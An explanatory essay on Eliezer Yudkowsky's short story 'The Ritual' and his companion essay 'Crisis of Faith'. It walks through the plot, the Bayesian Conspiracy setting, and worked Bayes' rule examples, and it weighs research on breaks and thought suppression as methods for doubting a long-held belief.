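# Yudkowsky's "The Ritual": a story about how to doubt a cherished belief

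## The story, its fictional world and the essay it follows

"The Ritual" is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, about a man who has to find out whether a belief he has built his life on is wrong. Yudkowsky published it on 11 October 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement. The day before, he had posted "Crisis of Faith" there, an essay on how to seriously doubt a long-held belief. The story shows an expert in this technique preparing to use it on himself.

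The expert is Jeffreyssai, who teaches rationality in a secret order. In "The Ritual", as published on the website Read the Sequences, he receives a woman from another secret society in the formal room he keeps for outsiders. She has expertise in a field that he lacks, and she has told him that he is probably wrong about something. He asks whether she is sure. She teases him with a made-up statistic, then admits that she isn't. She says that only he can decide, but that he should do whatever his people do when they consider abandoning a long-held premise of their existence. He concedes, and she leaves with a farewell that sounds final. Jeffreyssai sends word that his students must manage without him the next day, idles until nightfall and sleeps. In the morning he walks down three flights of stairs to a bare white room, where scratches on the wall record seven earlier visits, two of which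 changed his mind. He sits down facing a blank wall, reviews his techniques from memory, and asks himself the question. The story ends there, without revealing the question or the answer.

Jeffreyssai sets out to question his belief only because one person whose judgement he trusts thinks he is mistaken. None of his predictions has failed, no student has caught him in an error, and no mistake of his has harmed anyone.

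Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays between 2006 and 2009, according to the announcement of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was then a senior researcher. Readers call these essays the Sequences. Overcoming Bias, now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog, was a group blog at the time. In 2009 Yudkowsky spun off his own forum, LessWrong, for what the Asterisk essay *Rat Traps* calls "applied rationality".

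"The Ritual" is the last essay in "How to Actually Change Your Mind", the second book of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. MIRI made this ebook out of the Sequences in March 2015, and it has 333 essays in six books, according to LessWrong's page about *Rationality*. The second book ends with the part "Letting Go", as it does in Michael's (2018) condensed version, *Rationality: Abridged*. "Letting Go" runs from essay 121 to essay 130. The contents list in a LessWrong *Rationality Reading Group* post (2015) has "The Ritual" as number 130, directly after "Crisis of Faith", the essay it dramatises.

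### A world that keeps its knowledge secret

"The Ritual" is the fourth of five stories that LessWrong groups under the title *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. Their premise comes from Yudkowsky's essay "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret", which he posted in March 2008, just before the first story. According to the *Rationality Reading Group*'s summary, he argues that people neglect science because they think of it as freely available, and pursue cults instead because cults hide their secrets, even when the secrets are false. He suggests that science might fare better if it had robes, chants and an initiation.

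This joke is the premise of the stories. Secret societies called the Conspiracies hold the knowledge worth having, and everyone else has only what "Eld science" (roughly, ours) discovered and published. The Competitive Conspiracy descends from chess players and cage fighters, the Cooperative Conspiracy thinks about how groups work, and the Bardic Conspiracy is fond of drama. Jeffreyssai belongs to the Bayesian Conspiracy, whose members are called beisutsukai. According to the LessWrong Wiki's page on the *Beisutsukai*, the word combines a not quite correct Japanese rendering of "Bayes" with *tsukai*, "user".

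What they use is Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds compare two hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

In "Initiation Ceremony", the first of the stories (28 March 2008), a young candidate named Brennan must do a calculation of this kind in his head to find the probability that a certain person is a man. A quarter of the group are men and three quarters are women, so the old odds of man to woman are 1:3. The person is also a "Virtuist", as are half of the men and three quarters of the women, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2:3. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 2:9, which is a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18%,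 down from 25% before the evidence. Brennan gets this right, but his guide then tells him that the answer is one-sixth. The arithmetic is easier than the other part of the test, which is whether Brennan will stand by a correct answer when someone in authority contradicts him.

### The teacher, and the teacher tested

Brennan passes. In "The Failures of Eld Science" (12 May 2008), he is one of five students in Jeffreyssai's classroom. Jeffreyssai asks them how the great physicists of the twentieth century could have been wrong about quantum mechanics for more than thirty years. His own answer is that they thought thirty years was an acceptable amount of time.

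Jeffreyssai teaches speed by shouting. He stands over Brennan and demands to know how long he has to dodge a thrown knife, then how long he has to judge which of two attackers is more dangerous. Brennan shouts "less than a second" both times. In the same rhythm, Jeffreyssai asks how long it takes Brennan to change his mind when a new argument shows a flaw in his precious theory. Brennan shouts "less than a second" again, and Jeffreyssai roars at him for giving an answer because it fitted the pattern.

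When made to think, Brennan does better. He says he would see the problem at once, suspend judgement, and gather all the evidence afresh. If he had been attached to the theory, he would also use "the crisis-of-belief technique" to make sure he could honestly decide either way. He estimates this would take at least five minutes, perhaps up to an hour. Yudkowsky had therefore put the technique on the beisutsukai curriculum five months before he wrote the essay explaining it.

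Jeffreyssai then estimates how many original thoughts fit into a month. A month of sixteen-hour days has 28,800 minutes, enough for 5,760 thoughts at five minutes each, and he argues that surely no scientific problem needs so many. He admits that nobody really works at such a rate, but he is serious about the conclusion. In "Class Project" (31 May 2008), he gives the same five students one month to produce the correct theory of quantum gravity, which would unite quantum mechanics with general relativity and which Eld science never found. The story ends a few minutes into their attempt.

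The Conspiracy's secrecy helps it train students. In the earlier story, Brennan points out that Eld scientists published every solution as soon as they had it, so once someone solved a truly confusing problem, nobody else could practice on it. A physicist might face one such problem in a lifetime, with no practice beforehand. Because the Conspiracy keeps its answers secret, it can give the same problem to every new class.

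The last story, "Final Words", followed in 2009. Jeffreyssai sends the five away half-taught and tells them that he has never known how to create masters. He warns them against three flaws common among the beisutsukai. They look slightly harder for mistakes in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, they are too clever, and they are underconfident, which can lead them to take advice they should have refused. He says that mastery, if it comes, will come after their art has failed them, and that they cannot bring on that crisis artificially because it has to catch them by surprise. Such a crisis is a genuine disaster, unlike the essay's crisis of faith, which a person stages on a chosen day.

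In "The Ritual", Jeffreyssai chooses the day, and most of what makes him formidable in class doesn't help him. Within a page he has lost the argument to a woman with no training in his methods, who tells him to stop wincing at her inwardly. She reads his face, as his students always do when they try to find the answer he has in mind, but this time neither of them has the answer. He also has no audience and no time limit. He once gave Brennan five minutes to say something brilliant about quantum physics, but here he lets an afternoon and a night go by before he starts.

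This is probably not much of a double standard, since Brennan's hour was for a scientific theory he happened to like, while Jeffreyssai is putting a premise of his existence at risk. Readers also can't tell how fast Jeffreyssai is at the doubting itself, because Yudkowsky ends the story just as the doubting begins.

People who followed the blog in 2008 knew Jeffreyssai as a harsh teacher before they saw him concede in "The Ritual". The ebook reverses this order. "Initiation Ceremony" is number 213 there and the classroom stories come later still, so someone reading straight through reaches "The Ritual" before the other four stories and first meets Jeffreyssai just after he has been told that he is probably wrong.

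### What a ten-year-old could see

Jeffreyssai has someone to tell him that his belief may be wrong. "Crisis of Faith" deals with the more common predicament, in which nobody does. Yudkowsky writes that many people, including leading scientists, hold beliefs whose flaws a ten-year-old could point out on hearing them for the first time. He means errors that an unattached mind would drop without effort. The child's only advantage is having nothing invested in the belief. As one of the essay's first readers remarked, children are no better than adults at giving up silly beliefs of their own.

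Yudkowsky's example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate in economics and an Orthodox Jew. Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot go on disagreeing if each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them. Yudkowsky is "reasonably confident" that Aumann must have questioned his faith, and concludes that he "did not doubt successfully". If someone who knows the mathematics of belief that well can still keep a belief of this kind, then knowing the mathematics does not protect a person from doing so.

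Aumann is a vivid example but rather weak evidence. Yudkowsky offers nothing from Aumann himself about what he has doubted, when, or how hard. One commenter objected at once that Yudkowsky was claiming to know what Aumann thinks, and that people can believe one thing and perform another. That seems fair. Someone may sincerely keep his community's observances without believing the propositions an outsider assumes they rest on. If that is true of Aumann, he is not a case of failed doubt. The example also works only if Aumann's religious belief is false, which Yudkowsky takes for granted. An Orthodox reader could reply that Aumann doubted properly and reached the right answer. The general claim doesn't depend on Aumann, though. It requires only that some able people sincerely believe something foolish, and most readers will be able to think of examples.

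The harder problem is that none of these people can tell which of their beliefs is the foolish one. Yudkowsky observes that by the time someone knows a belief is an error, they have already overcome it. Advice on how to give up a false belief therefore comes too late. People need a way to question a belief that might be true, one that would lead them to drop the belief if it is false and keep it if it is true. Most of the essay offers practical help with this: signs that a belief needs such questioning, advice on preparing, and a long list of techniques.

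Yudkowsky compares a mind that cannot doubt in this way to a blind eye, whose retina sends the same signal whatever light falls on it. Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. Suppose a woman re-examines an old belief and still holds it afterwards. If she would have kept it whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1:1, so she has learned nothing and her odds should not change. Suppose instead, for illustration, that true beliefs survive her scrutiny nine times in ten and false ones only three times in ten. The ratio is then 3:1, and prior odds of 2:1 in favour of the belief should become 6:1. Whatever the figures, surviving an examination supports a belief only to the extent that a false belief would have been more likely to fail it.

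Cached thoughts usually spoil the examination. A computer caches results so that it can fetch them instead of computing them again. Similarly, a cached thought is a ready-made answer that comes to mind before a person has considered the question afresh. To catch his readers doing this, Yudkowsky asks what general strategy a religious person would have to follow to escape their religion. He imagines his readers, most of them unbelievers, reciting the standard points: there is no evidence for God, believers make excuses for what God does in the Bible, and they should learn to use Occam's razor (the rule that prefers the simpler explanation). "Wrong! Wrong wrong wrong!" he writes. His readers thought of all this years ago, and believers have equally familiar replies, such as that God's ways are mysterious, so both sides are repeating cached thoughts.

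Yudkowsky agrees that Occam's razor has a far better record than faith. But a person who wants to doubt a belief in earnest, and who usually defends it with Occam's razor, has to question that defence too. She has to ask whether the razor really favours this belief, whether she has understood the razor correctly, and whether simplicity has worked well as a criterion in cases like this one. As an example of misunderstanding the razor, he notes that some people think it rules out the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He asks her to put as much effort into these questions as a believer would need to leave a religion, because until then she can't know that her own head is any less full of nonsense than the believer's.

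## How the doubt begins and how Jeffreyssai prepares

The story opens in the middle of an argument. Jeffreyssai lets out a long breath and asks his visitor whether she is sure. In the text on Read the Sequences, she replies, "do I have to be absolutely certain before my advice can shift your opinions?" She then asks whether it isn't enough that she is the expert in this field and he is not.

She has come on business for her own secret society, which Yudkowsky never names. He describes only her clothes, a pink leather jumpsuit with gloves and a hood. One reader asked in the comments which Conspiracy she represented, and nobody answered. Yudkowsky said there that he wrote the story to appear nonspecific, and naming her society would have given away what kind of belief is at stake.

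Her reply uses a beisutsukai rule against Jeffreyssai, himself a beisutsukai. Yudkowsky explains the rule in another essay, *Absolute Authority*. He writes that people who are used to certainty sort their sources into trustworthy and worthless, so when a scientist admits that she could be wrong, they take it as a confession of guilt. He suspects that school is partly to blame, because pupils have to accept what the teacher tells them but are free to reject a classmate's suggestion. Jeffreyssai would be making the same mistake if he dismissed his visitor for being less than certain.

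Jeffreyssai may be tempted to avoid the issue. His first "Are you sure?" is partly a debating move, since a "no" would let him do so. The woman he is talking to is debating too, and cheerfully tells him that she isn't trying to be a rationalist, only to win an argument with one. He then says that she has always given him good counsel and asks again whether she is sure, this time "not for the sake of arguing" but because he wants to know.

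"Pretty sure," she says, and starts to quote statistics about 985 out of 1,000 cases like his. She never finishes the sentence, but presumably the 985 were wrong. If the figure were real, the odds against him would be about 66 to 1, and he would hardly need a ritual. But she laughs at the look on his face and admits she isn't sure of anything except that he should do whatever his people do in such cases.

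Jeffreyssai says "I concede," meaning only that he has to examine the belief. He hasn't agreed that it is false; if he had, he could skip the examination.

### What an unsure expert is worth

Some invented numbers show why this is the right amount to concede. Suppose Jeffreyssai is 90% confident in his belief, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that his visitor is five times as likely to tell him he is wrong if he is wrong as if he is right. By Bayes' rule, his odds fall to 9 to 5, or about 64%.

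Of a hundred people in his position, ninety would be right and ten would be wrong. The visitor would warn half of those who are wrong, which is five people, and a tenth of those who are right, which is nine. If all Jeffreyssai knows is that she has warned him, he is one of these fourteen people, nine of whom are right.

So he should still think his belief more likely true than false. Her warning would have to be nine times as likely if he were wrong as if he were right to bring him down to even odds. But the chance that he is wrong has risen from 10% to about 36%, and for a premise of his existence, that easily justifies missing a day's classes. Arguably a 10% chance already did. If so, her warning is mainly useful for choosing which of his many beliefs to spend the day on.

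The factor of five applies to her opinion alone, and it would change if he knew her reasons. Yudkowsky explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with the example of a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 9%. Someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on should stay at 90% after hearing that it is night. Expert opinion is indirect evidence, as night is in this example, because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who fully knows and understands the arguments learns little more from hearing that an expert accepts them.

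Yudkowsky allows that an expert's opinion always carries a little weight beyond the arguments she gives. She is more likely to have heard of any counterevidence, and may judge a step in the argument by intuitions that took thirty years to form. Still, Jeffreyssai should mostly replace the visitor's opinion with her reasons once he knows them. If he finds her argument for himself the next day and then gives her opinion full weight again, he counts the same evidence twice.

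It is odd, then, that Jeffreyssai asks her twice how sure she is but never why she thinks so. Perhaps she told him before the story opens. If she didn't, he is about to sit alone and think about a question in her field without her knowledge of it. Careful thought may show him that he has been dodging an objection, but it won't supply facts he has never learned. She does say that only he can decide, which suggests that the question is at least partly about his own life, which he knows better than she does.

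### Five warning signs

For people who get no such visit, *Crisis of Faith* lists five signs to look for: the belief has been in their mind for a long time, is surrounded by familiar arguments and refutations, has sunk costs (such as time, money or public declarations), has emotional consequences, and has become mixed up with their personality.

These signs show that the person would find the belief hard to drop if it were false, but they don't disprove it. Yudkowsky points out that they fit Richard Dawkins's belief in evolutionary biology as well as they fit the Pope's Catholicism. Dawkins has believed in evolution for decades, has heard every objection to it, and has built a public career on it. A true belief at the centre of someone's life will show all five signs about as easily as a false one, so finding them should leave the probability that the belief is true roughly unchanged.

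Yudkowsky also insists on this for a practical reason. He wants a reader to be able to say "My belief has these warning signs" without having to say "My belief is false", because someone who thought the first implied the second would have a strong motive not to look for the signs.

"Roughly" is needed above because the signs may count slightly against a belief. In *Absolute Authority*, Yudkowsky writes that the statements people are fanatical about are far less likely to be correct than dull ones such as "the Sun is larger than the Moon". People don't get fanatical without opposition, and when two camps are each certain of opposite things, at least one of them is wrong. A belief surrounded by arguments and strong feelings is therefore, on average, less likely to be correct than one that nobody disputes. But this only compares disputed beliefs with undisputed ones, so it doesn't help someone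 choose between two sides of a live dispute, such as Dawkins and the Pope.

Jeffreyssai's belief clearly has two of the signs, since the visitor calls it "a long-held premise of your existence". Yudkowsky also hints at the emotional consequences. While the visitor waits for him to speak, Jeffreyssai looks out at the sunlight and asks himself why anyone would wish for things to stay the same forever. When he tells her that he means to visit her again, she answers that it won't be the same. Sunk costs are likely for a man of his age and position, but the story mentions none. Readers also don't see any familiar arguments and refutations, because the story gives no arguments on either side.

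The signs mark a belief that is hard to doubt, but Yudkowsky doesn't want a full crisis over every such belief. He writes that there is no need to bother if the belief is as solid as gravity. Because many believers would love to conclude that God is as solid as gravity, he suggests imagining what a sceptic would say to that claim. He adds that a person who feels a little unstable inwardly, and notices that he is hunting for reasons why the belief is still sound, should probably go ahead with the crisis.

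### A day of doing nothing

After the visitor leaves, Jeffreyssai sighs and takes some comfort in having a set procedure to follow until the challenge itself. He warns his students that there will be a test after their day without him. Then he reads a hundred pages of a borrowed textbook, which isn't very good. He wanders around his house checking for thefts and finds a deck of cards missing. He watches the sun set.

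Most of this dramatizes the advice in *Crisis of Faith*. Yudkowsky tells readers to rest the day before, set aside some uninterrupted hours, sit somewhere quiet, clear their minds of the standard arguments and try to see the question from scratch. He warns them against doing this in a spare moment, or rushing through it so they can say they have done their duty to doubt. Jeffreyssai cancels his classes to free up the time and has a quiet room downstairs.

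Some evidence suggests that putting a problem aside helps people solve it. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* cites a meta-analysis of 117 studies in which people who took a break from a problem did better by a modest 0.29 standard deviations on average. An easy task during the break helped more than a demanding task or none at all, so bad textbooks may be a good choice of reading. In most of this research people take the break after they have worked on the problem, whereas Jeffreyssai takes his first. A separate meta-analysis of 92 studies of decisions found a slightly smaller benefit, 0.22, for breaks like his. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* adds that the benefit depends on the type of problem, the activity and the length of the break. But someone with a cherished belief may not want the answer the way someone stuck on a puzzle does, and these studies don't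 show that a restful day makes an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept.

Jeffreyssai also lets his thoughts drift, "only blocking out every thought that had ever previously occurred to him". He forbids himself to reach any conclusion, or even to have any idea of where his thoughts are heading.

The ban on conclusions comes from *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, where Yudkowsky quotes a passage about Norman Maier. Maier noticed that groups propose solutions as soon as they start discussing a problem. The members grow attached to their own proposals, and better ones never come up. Maier therefore told groups to propose nothing until they had discussed the problem as thoroughly as they could. Jeffreyssai has no group, but he could just as easily grow attached to the first answer he thinks of.

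Banning even a guess at the answer is stricter, probably for a reason Yudkowsky gives in *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think*. He quotes a study by Griffin and Tversky (1992), who asked 24 colleagues choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, they were only 66% confident in their predictions, yet all but one took the job they had rated as more likely. Yudkowsky concluded that once he could guess what his answer would be, he had in all probability already decided.

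This is weak support for a general rule. A reader who looked up the paper found that it also cites contrary research. In work by Vallone and colleagues, 92 students predicted what they would do later in the academic year. They were 78.7% confident on average but right only 69.1% of the time, so they departed from their predictions more often than they expected to. The same reader noted that people weighing job offers have had far longer than the half-second in which Yudkowsky says we can usually guess our answer. If Yudkowsky is right about the half-second, Jeffreyssai's precaution comes too late, because he heard the question while his visitor was still in the room and would have guessed his answer before she left.

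In the morning Jeffreyssai wakes with "the chaos of the night's dreaming fresh in his mind" and tries to keep that feeling as he goes downstairs. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this in the essay, and the story doesn't explain it. Presumably a mind still disordered from dreaming has not yet settled back into its usual answers.

### Can anyone block an old thought?

The rule about old thoughts is meant to keep out cached ones, but the story's first readers disagreed about it. One agreed that repeating the same thoughts is useless, but worried that a strict ban would also stop a person from taking an old idea further or in a new direction. Another replied that Jeffreyssai is working everything out afresh, so he will reach any sound earlier thought again and can then develop it however he likes. A third hoped he had not already thought "I should probably stop this process", since the rule would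 then forbid him from thinking it again.

The reply addresses the worry that good ideas will get lost, but it doesn't show that the ideas that come back are good. Jeffreyssai still has the same attachments when he thinks again, so a comfortable excuse may come back as readily as a sound argument.

A reader with years of Buddhist meditation experience doubted that blocking thoughts was a good method, because forcing his own to stop had always worked badly. He compared thoughts to the wheels of a bicycle and advised people to stop pedalling rather than brake. When he did this, his old thoughts faded within a few days, and cleverer, more original ones replaced them. The new thoughts were even more distracting when he meditated, but Jeffreyssai would welcome them.

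Psychologists long shared the meditator's view of suppressing thoughts, mainly because of an experiment in which people try not to think of a white bear. Niczyporuk (2025) reviewed this research in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* and found that suppression usually works while people are doing it, except perhaps when their minds are busy with something else. The evidence is shaky for the experiment's famous result, that the bear comes to mind more often afterwards. In one meta-analysis, 46% of the cases showed the opposite, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for bias towards small studies.

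In a second kind of experiment, people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. Later they remember the suppressed words less well than words they were never reminded of. This suggests that people can block a thought, and that a sound thought may not come back by itself. If Jeffreyssai pushes away a good argument all afternoon, he might find it harder to recall the next morning. But word pairs are very different from arguments about the premise of one's existence, and nobody in these experiments had to suppress everything they had ever thought about a subject.

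The meditator's view may be close to the story's. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* notes that "try not to think" can mean blocking a thought directly, replacing it with another, distracting oneself or letting the mind wander, among other things. Jeffreyssai does at least three of these in one afternoon. Yudkowsky also writes that Jeffreyssai keeps his mind idle without spending energy on it, and that he would have sweated over this years ago. It sounds as if he once had to hold his thoughts back by effort and has since learned to stop pursuing them.

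### Hours or months

Jeffreyssai clears one day for the challenge, and *Crisis of Faith* asks for "some uninterrupted hours". One of the essay's first readers objected that a proper crisis takes him longer "by orders of magnitude". He argued that he shouldn't rush to drop a belief that might be right, and that if it is wrong, he has already shown he can think about it at length and still get it badly wrong, so he has little reason to trust a quick second attempt. He also didn't want to spend the rest of his life worrying that he had missed something. A perfect reasoner could go through the key points in an afternoon, but wouldn't need a crisis of faith. He concluded that he didn't have time to stage one for every belief that deserved it.

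Another reader answered that he usually believes false things because he has never really thought about them. He has only thought about how nice it would be if they were true, or repeated what he has read. He thought a few hours would probably be enough to start thinking properly. A third reader doubted that anyone can make a major change of outlook just by deciding to. He saw the exercise as a way of loosening a belief, so that the person takes the evidence seriously during the slow review that follows. One day, he wrote, the person notices that they no longer hold the old outlook.

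Two readers of "The Ritual" reported just this. One had changed his mind once in his life. It took several years, and then one afternoon he discovered he no longer believed what he used to. The other had written down all the changes of mind he could remember and found the same pattern. While reading or thinking, he would suddenly notice that he no longer held a belief.

These are a handful of recollections, and people may well remember the moment of noticing better than the years before it. But if they are typical, people can begin doubting a belief within a day but often need longer to finish. The story is more optimistic, since Jeffreyssai has scratched a verdict on the wall for each of his seven earlier visits. He may be better at this than other people, or some of those verdicts may have been only what he thought by the end of the day.

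## What happens in the white room

Jeffreyssai receives outsiders in a room of glass and polished silver, but he doubts his beliefs in the least fashionable room in his house. That room is white, with a row of plaques along one wall and two sets of tally marks scratched underneath, and he keeps everything else he needs in his head.

### Three mottoes and a red slash

Jeffreyssai painted the plaques when he was younger. In the text on Read the Sequences, he did this to burn the ideas into his mind with each brushstroke. Making the plaques probably mattered more than displaying them, since he now sits with his back to them.

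Yudkowsky quotes three of them, all from real writings. "That which can be destroyed by the truth should be" is by the American fantasy novelist P. C. Hodgell, and a character says it in her novel *Seeker's Mask* (1994). A version circulates on Facebook attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, but Schakohl (2019), in *Did Carl Sagan Say This Quote About Truth?*, found no evidence that Sagan ever said it. Yudkowsky had credited Hodgell in 2006, when he quoted her under the virtue of relinquishment in "Twelve Virtues of Rationality".

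Hodgell's line covers only the beliefs that should be given up. *Litany of Hodgell*, a wiki page by enye-word, Ravid and Multicore, adds a companion line by Yudkowsky: "That which the truth nourishes should thrive." The story doesn't mention a plaque with this second line, although Jeffreyssai kept his belief on five of his seven visits.

Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist at the University of Chicago, wrote "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it." *Quotations*, a page on the website about his work, cites his book *Focusing* (1978) as the source. Yudkowsky's readers know the passage as a litany set out in lines, but a contributor to LessWrong's *Talk:Litany of Gendlin* found it on page 140 of the second edition and reports that Gendlin wrote it as prose.

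In *Focusing*, a book about therapy, Gendlin describes how people feel better after learning something bad about a problem they have, though logically they should feel worse. The truth in therapy is often a feeling the person already has, so they are almost literally "already enduring it." Yudkowsky applies the line to facts of every kind, including whether God exists, and it is less obvious that people are already enduring those.

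Yudkowsky wrote the line "Curiosity seeks to annihilate itself" in the first of his "Twelve Virtues". He quotes it again in *The Meditation on Curiosity* with the rest of the sentence, which adds that all curiosity wants an answer. Someone who enjoys wondering about a question and hopes to keep wondering isn't curious in this sense.

One more small plaque shows only a red horizontal slash. Yudkowsky remarks that symbols can stand for anything, and he never explains this one.

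### Facing the blank wall

Jeffreyssai faces the blank wall to avoid visual distractions. Facing away from the plaques may also help because mottoes he has known for decades could easily call up cached thoughts. The tally is on the same wall as the plaques, so he also can't look at his score while he is making up his mind.

He then goes through his methods from memory. He uses a master mnemonic to recall the other mnemonics, and uses those to recall the "seven major principles and sixty-two specific techniques" he is most likely to need. He is about to think about things he would rather avoid, and having to look up a technique would be a good excuse to stop.

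He adds to these a mnemonic for his own fourteen most embarrassing oversights. The story gives no reason, but Salamon (2010) recommends much the same thing in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*. She advises using memories of past errors to become curious and afraid of being wrong, and then searching for evidence against your view as if your life were being bet on someone else's theory. She also compares a person's reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. If you know what he tends to be wrong about, you can listen to him safely and be skeptical of some of what he says.

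The sixty-two techniques would work for anyone, whereas the fourteen oversights show Jeffreyssai where he in particular goes wrong. Salamon concedes in a footnote that people can't really discount bad advice this way, according to studies Yudkowsky has pointed to. But she thinks keeping track of when the friend is right should at least help.

### Looking where it hurts

Yudkowsky doesn't name any of the seven principles or sixty-two techniques. He lists about two dozen techniques, by his count, in *Crisis of Faith*, and these are the best guide to what Jeffreyssai is rehearsing.

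The list begins with looking for the belief's weakest points. In *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, Yudkowsky, who left Judaism himself, suspects that most educated Orthodox Jews have questioned their faith, but at points they knew they could defend. They ask how seven days of creation can fit with 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, and they have a clever answer ready. Without prompting, they are much less likely to ask why God killed the firstborn children of Egypt to persuade an unelected Pharaoh, although they read the passage every year. Reciting the clever answer feels good, so they come away from their doubts with a stronger faith.

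Yudkowsky thinks people instinctively avoid the weak points of their beliefs, as they avoid a hot stove. He tells them to think deliberately about whatever hurts the most, then to ask what an intelligent opponent would say to their first reply, and to their second. A related technique, "singlethink", is to notice the thoughts that appear briefly before they refuse to think them.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a family story. At his great-grandmother's funeral, his grand-uncle said that God had called her back piece by piece, taking her memory, then her speech and finally her smile. Yudkowsky writes that believers usually avoid connecting God with such things. His grand-uncle left the religion not long after the funeral, but he had also just spent years caring for his dying mother, and he might have lost his faith regardless of what he said there.

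Pain is also an imperfect guide to weakness in a belief. A mother whose son is missing at sea finds the thought of his death unbearable whether or not he is dead. She can learn from the pain what she has avoided thinking about, but not what she would conclude if she thought about it.

The two litanies are meant to make such thoughts bearable. Yudkowsky recommends reciting Gendlin's passage while facing the painful possibility. It includes the line "Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." The Litany of Tarski is for someone who doesn't yet know the answer. Dixon-Luinenburg, Gyrodiot and Aaron describe it in *Litany of Tarski* as a template that works for any statement, named after Alfred Tarski, who tried to define truth. In Yudkowsky's example, a man is anxious to know whether a locked box contains a diamond. He tells himself that if it does, he wants to believe that it does, and if it doesn't,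 he wants to believe that it doesn't. The litany ends, "Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want."

The man should then imagine that the box is empty, and consider what he would gain by knowing this and lose by believing it held a diamond. Similarly, Yudkowsky would have a religious person fully imagine a world without God, as the best sceptic would want them to, until they accept that in such a world they would be better off not believing. He thinks that people who can't accept this emotionally can't have a crisis of faith.

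Narrowing a question helps a person see it afresh. The website Read the Sequences reprints a passage from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* about a student who can't think of anything to write about the town of Bozeman. Her teacher narrows the topic to the main street, but she still can't write anything. He then angrily tells her to write about the front of the opera house, starting with the upper left-hand brick. She has no cached thoughts about that brick, so she has to look at it. Someone who doubts the power of prayer could likewise start with the last thing they prayed for and what happened next.

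The list also includes delaying conclusions, which Jeffreyssai practised all through the previous day. Yudkowsky adds that people should try for at least five minutes before giving up, especially when they are arguing the devil's side.

### Why he can't expect to be reassured

Curiosity is harder, because nobody can produce it at will. In *The Meditation on Curiosity*, Yudkowsky compares trying to will curiosity with trying to will a cold foot to feel warm. Many people question their beliefs out of duty instead. They think of an objection, find a counterargument and stop there. After doing this a few times, they feel they have done enough. They want to *have investigated*, as some people want to be authors without wanting to write.

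Yudkowsky's remedy is conservation of expected evidence, the rule that before looking, people can't expect evidence to shift their belief in a particular direction on average. Suppose a woman is 70% confident in a belief and is about to look into one argument. She thinks there is a 60% chance that this will raise her confidence to 80%. The rule tells her how far it must fall otherwise:

0.70 = (0.60 × 0.80) + (0.40 × new confidence)

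The first product is 0.48, which leaves 0.22 for the second, so her new confidence would have to be 0.22 / 0.40, or 55%. Her better than even chance of a small gain in confidence is balanced by a smaller chance of a larger loss. If she expects to end up at 80% whatever she finds, she should be at 80% already.

People break this rule when they count every possible result in their favour. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life proved an accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. But if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it. Similarly, a believer can't count both answered and unanswered prayers as evidence for God by calling the unanswered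 ones a test of faith.

A rule about evidence can apply to Jeffreyssai even as he stares at a blank wall, because he can make discoveries by thinking. One reader of *Crisis of Faith* observed that discovering a contradiction among one's own beliefs is a kind of evidence. Jeffreyssai can't know beforehand whether such discoveries will support his belief or count against it.

The rule helps with curiosity because it leaves the outcome of each argument open. Yudkowsky writes that someone at 70% should be as ready to drop to 69% as to rise to 71%. This is correct for steps of equal size. When the steps differ in size, as in the woman's case, their chances differ too, and only the average, weighted by those chances, has to stay the same.

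### Two changes of mind in seven visits

The plus column on the wall has two marks, for the times Jeffreyssai changed his mind, and the minus column has five. According to the story, if the plus column stayed empty "after a while", the owner of such a room might as well admit that he lacks the ability to change his mind, unless he was born knowing the truth about everything. He almost certainly wasn't. Greenberg (2015) points out in *Finding Our False Beliefs* that everyone has to admit that some of their beliefs are false.

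But seven visits test only seven beliefs. Suppose that 30% of the beliefs a person brings to the room are false, and that she always drops the false ones and keeps the true ones. Each visit then has a 70% chance of ending without a change, and the chance of seven such visits in a row is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8%. If only 5% of the beliefs are false, the chance is about 70%.

Someone who can never change his mind is certain to get seven minuses. If 30% of the beliefs are false, he is about twelve times as likely as she is to get this result, so seven minuses are strong evidence that a person lacks the ability. If 5% are false, he is only 1.4 times as likely to get it, and seven minuses are very weak evidence. It would take about 49 visits without a change to make the evidence as strong as in the first case.

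The higher figure is probably closer for Jeffreyssai, because he doesn't choose which beliefs to examine at random. If he always waits for a serious reason to doubt, such as a warning from an expert he trusts, many of the beliefs he examines should turn out to be false. An empty column would therefore have been a bad sign.

His two pluses show that he can change his mind, but not that he was right to, since he would have scratched the same mark after giving up a true belief. The five minuses don't show that the beliefs he kept were true either. A man who tossed a coin on each visit would get exactly two pluses in seven about 16% of the time. The perfect examiner, with 30% of her beliefs false, would get them about 32% of the time. That is only about twice as often, so the tally is weak evidence of which one he resembles.

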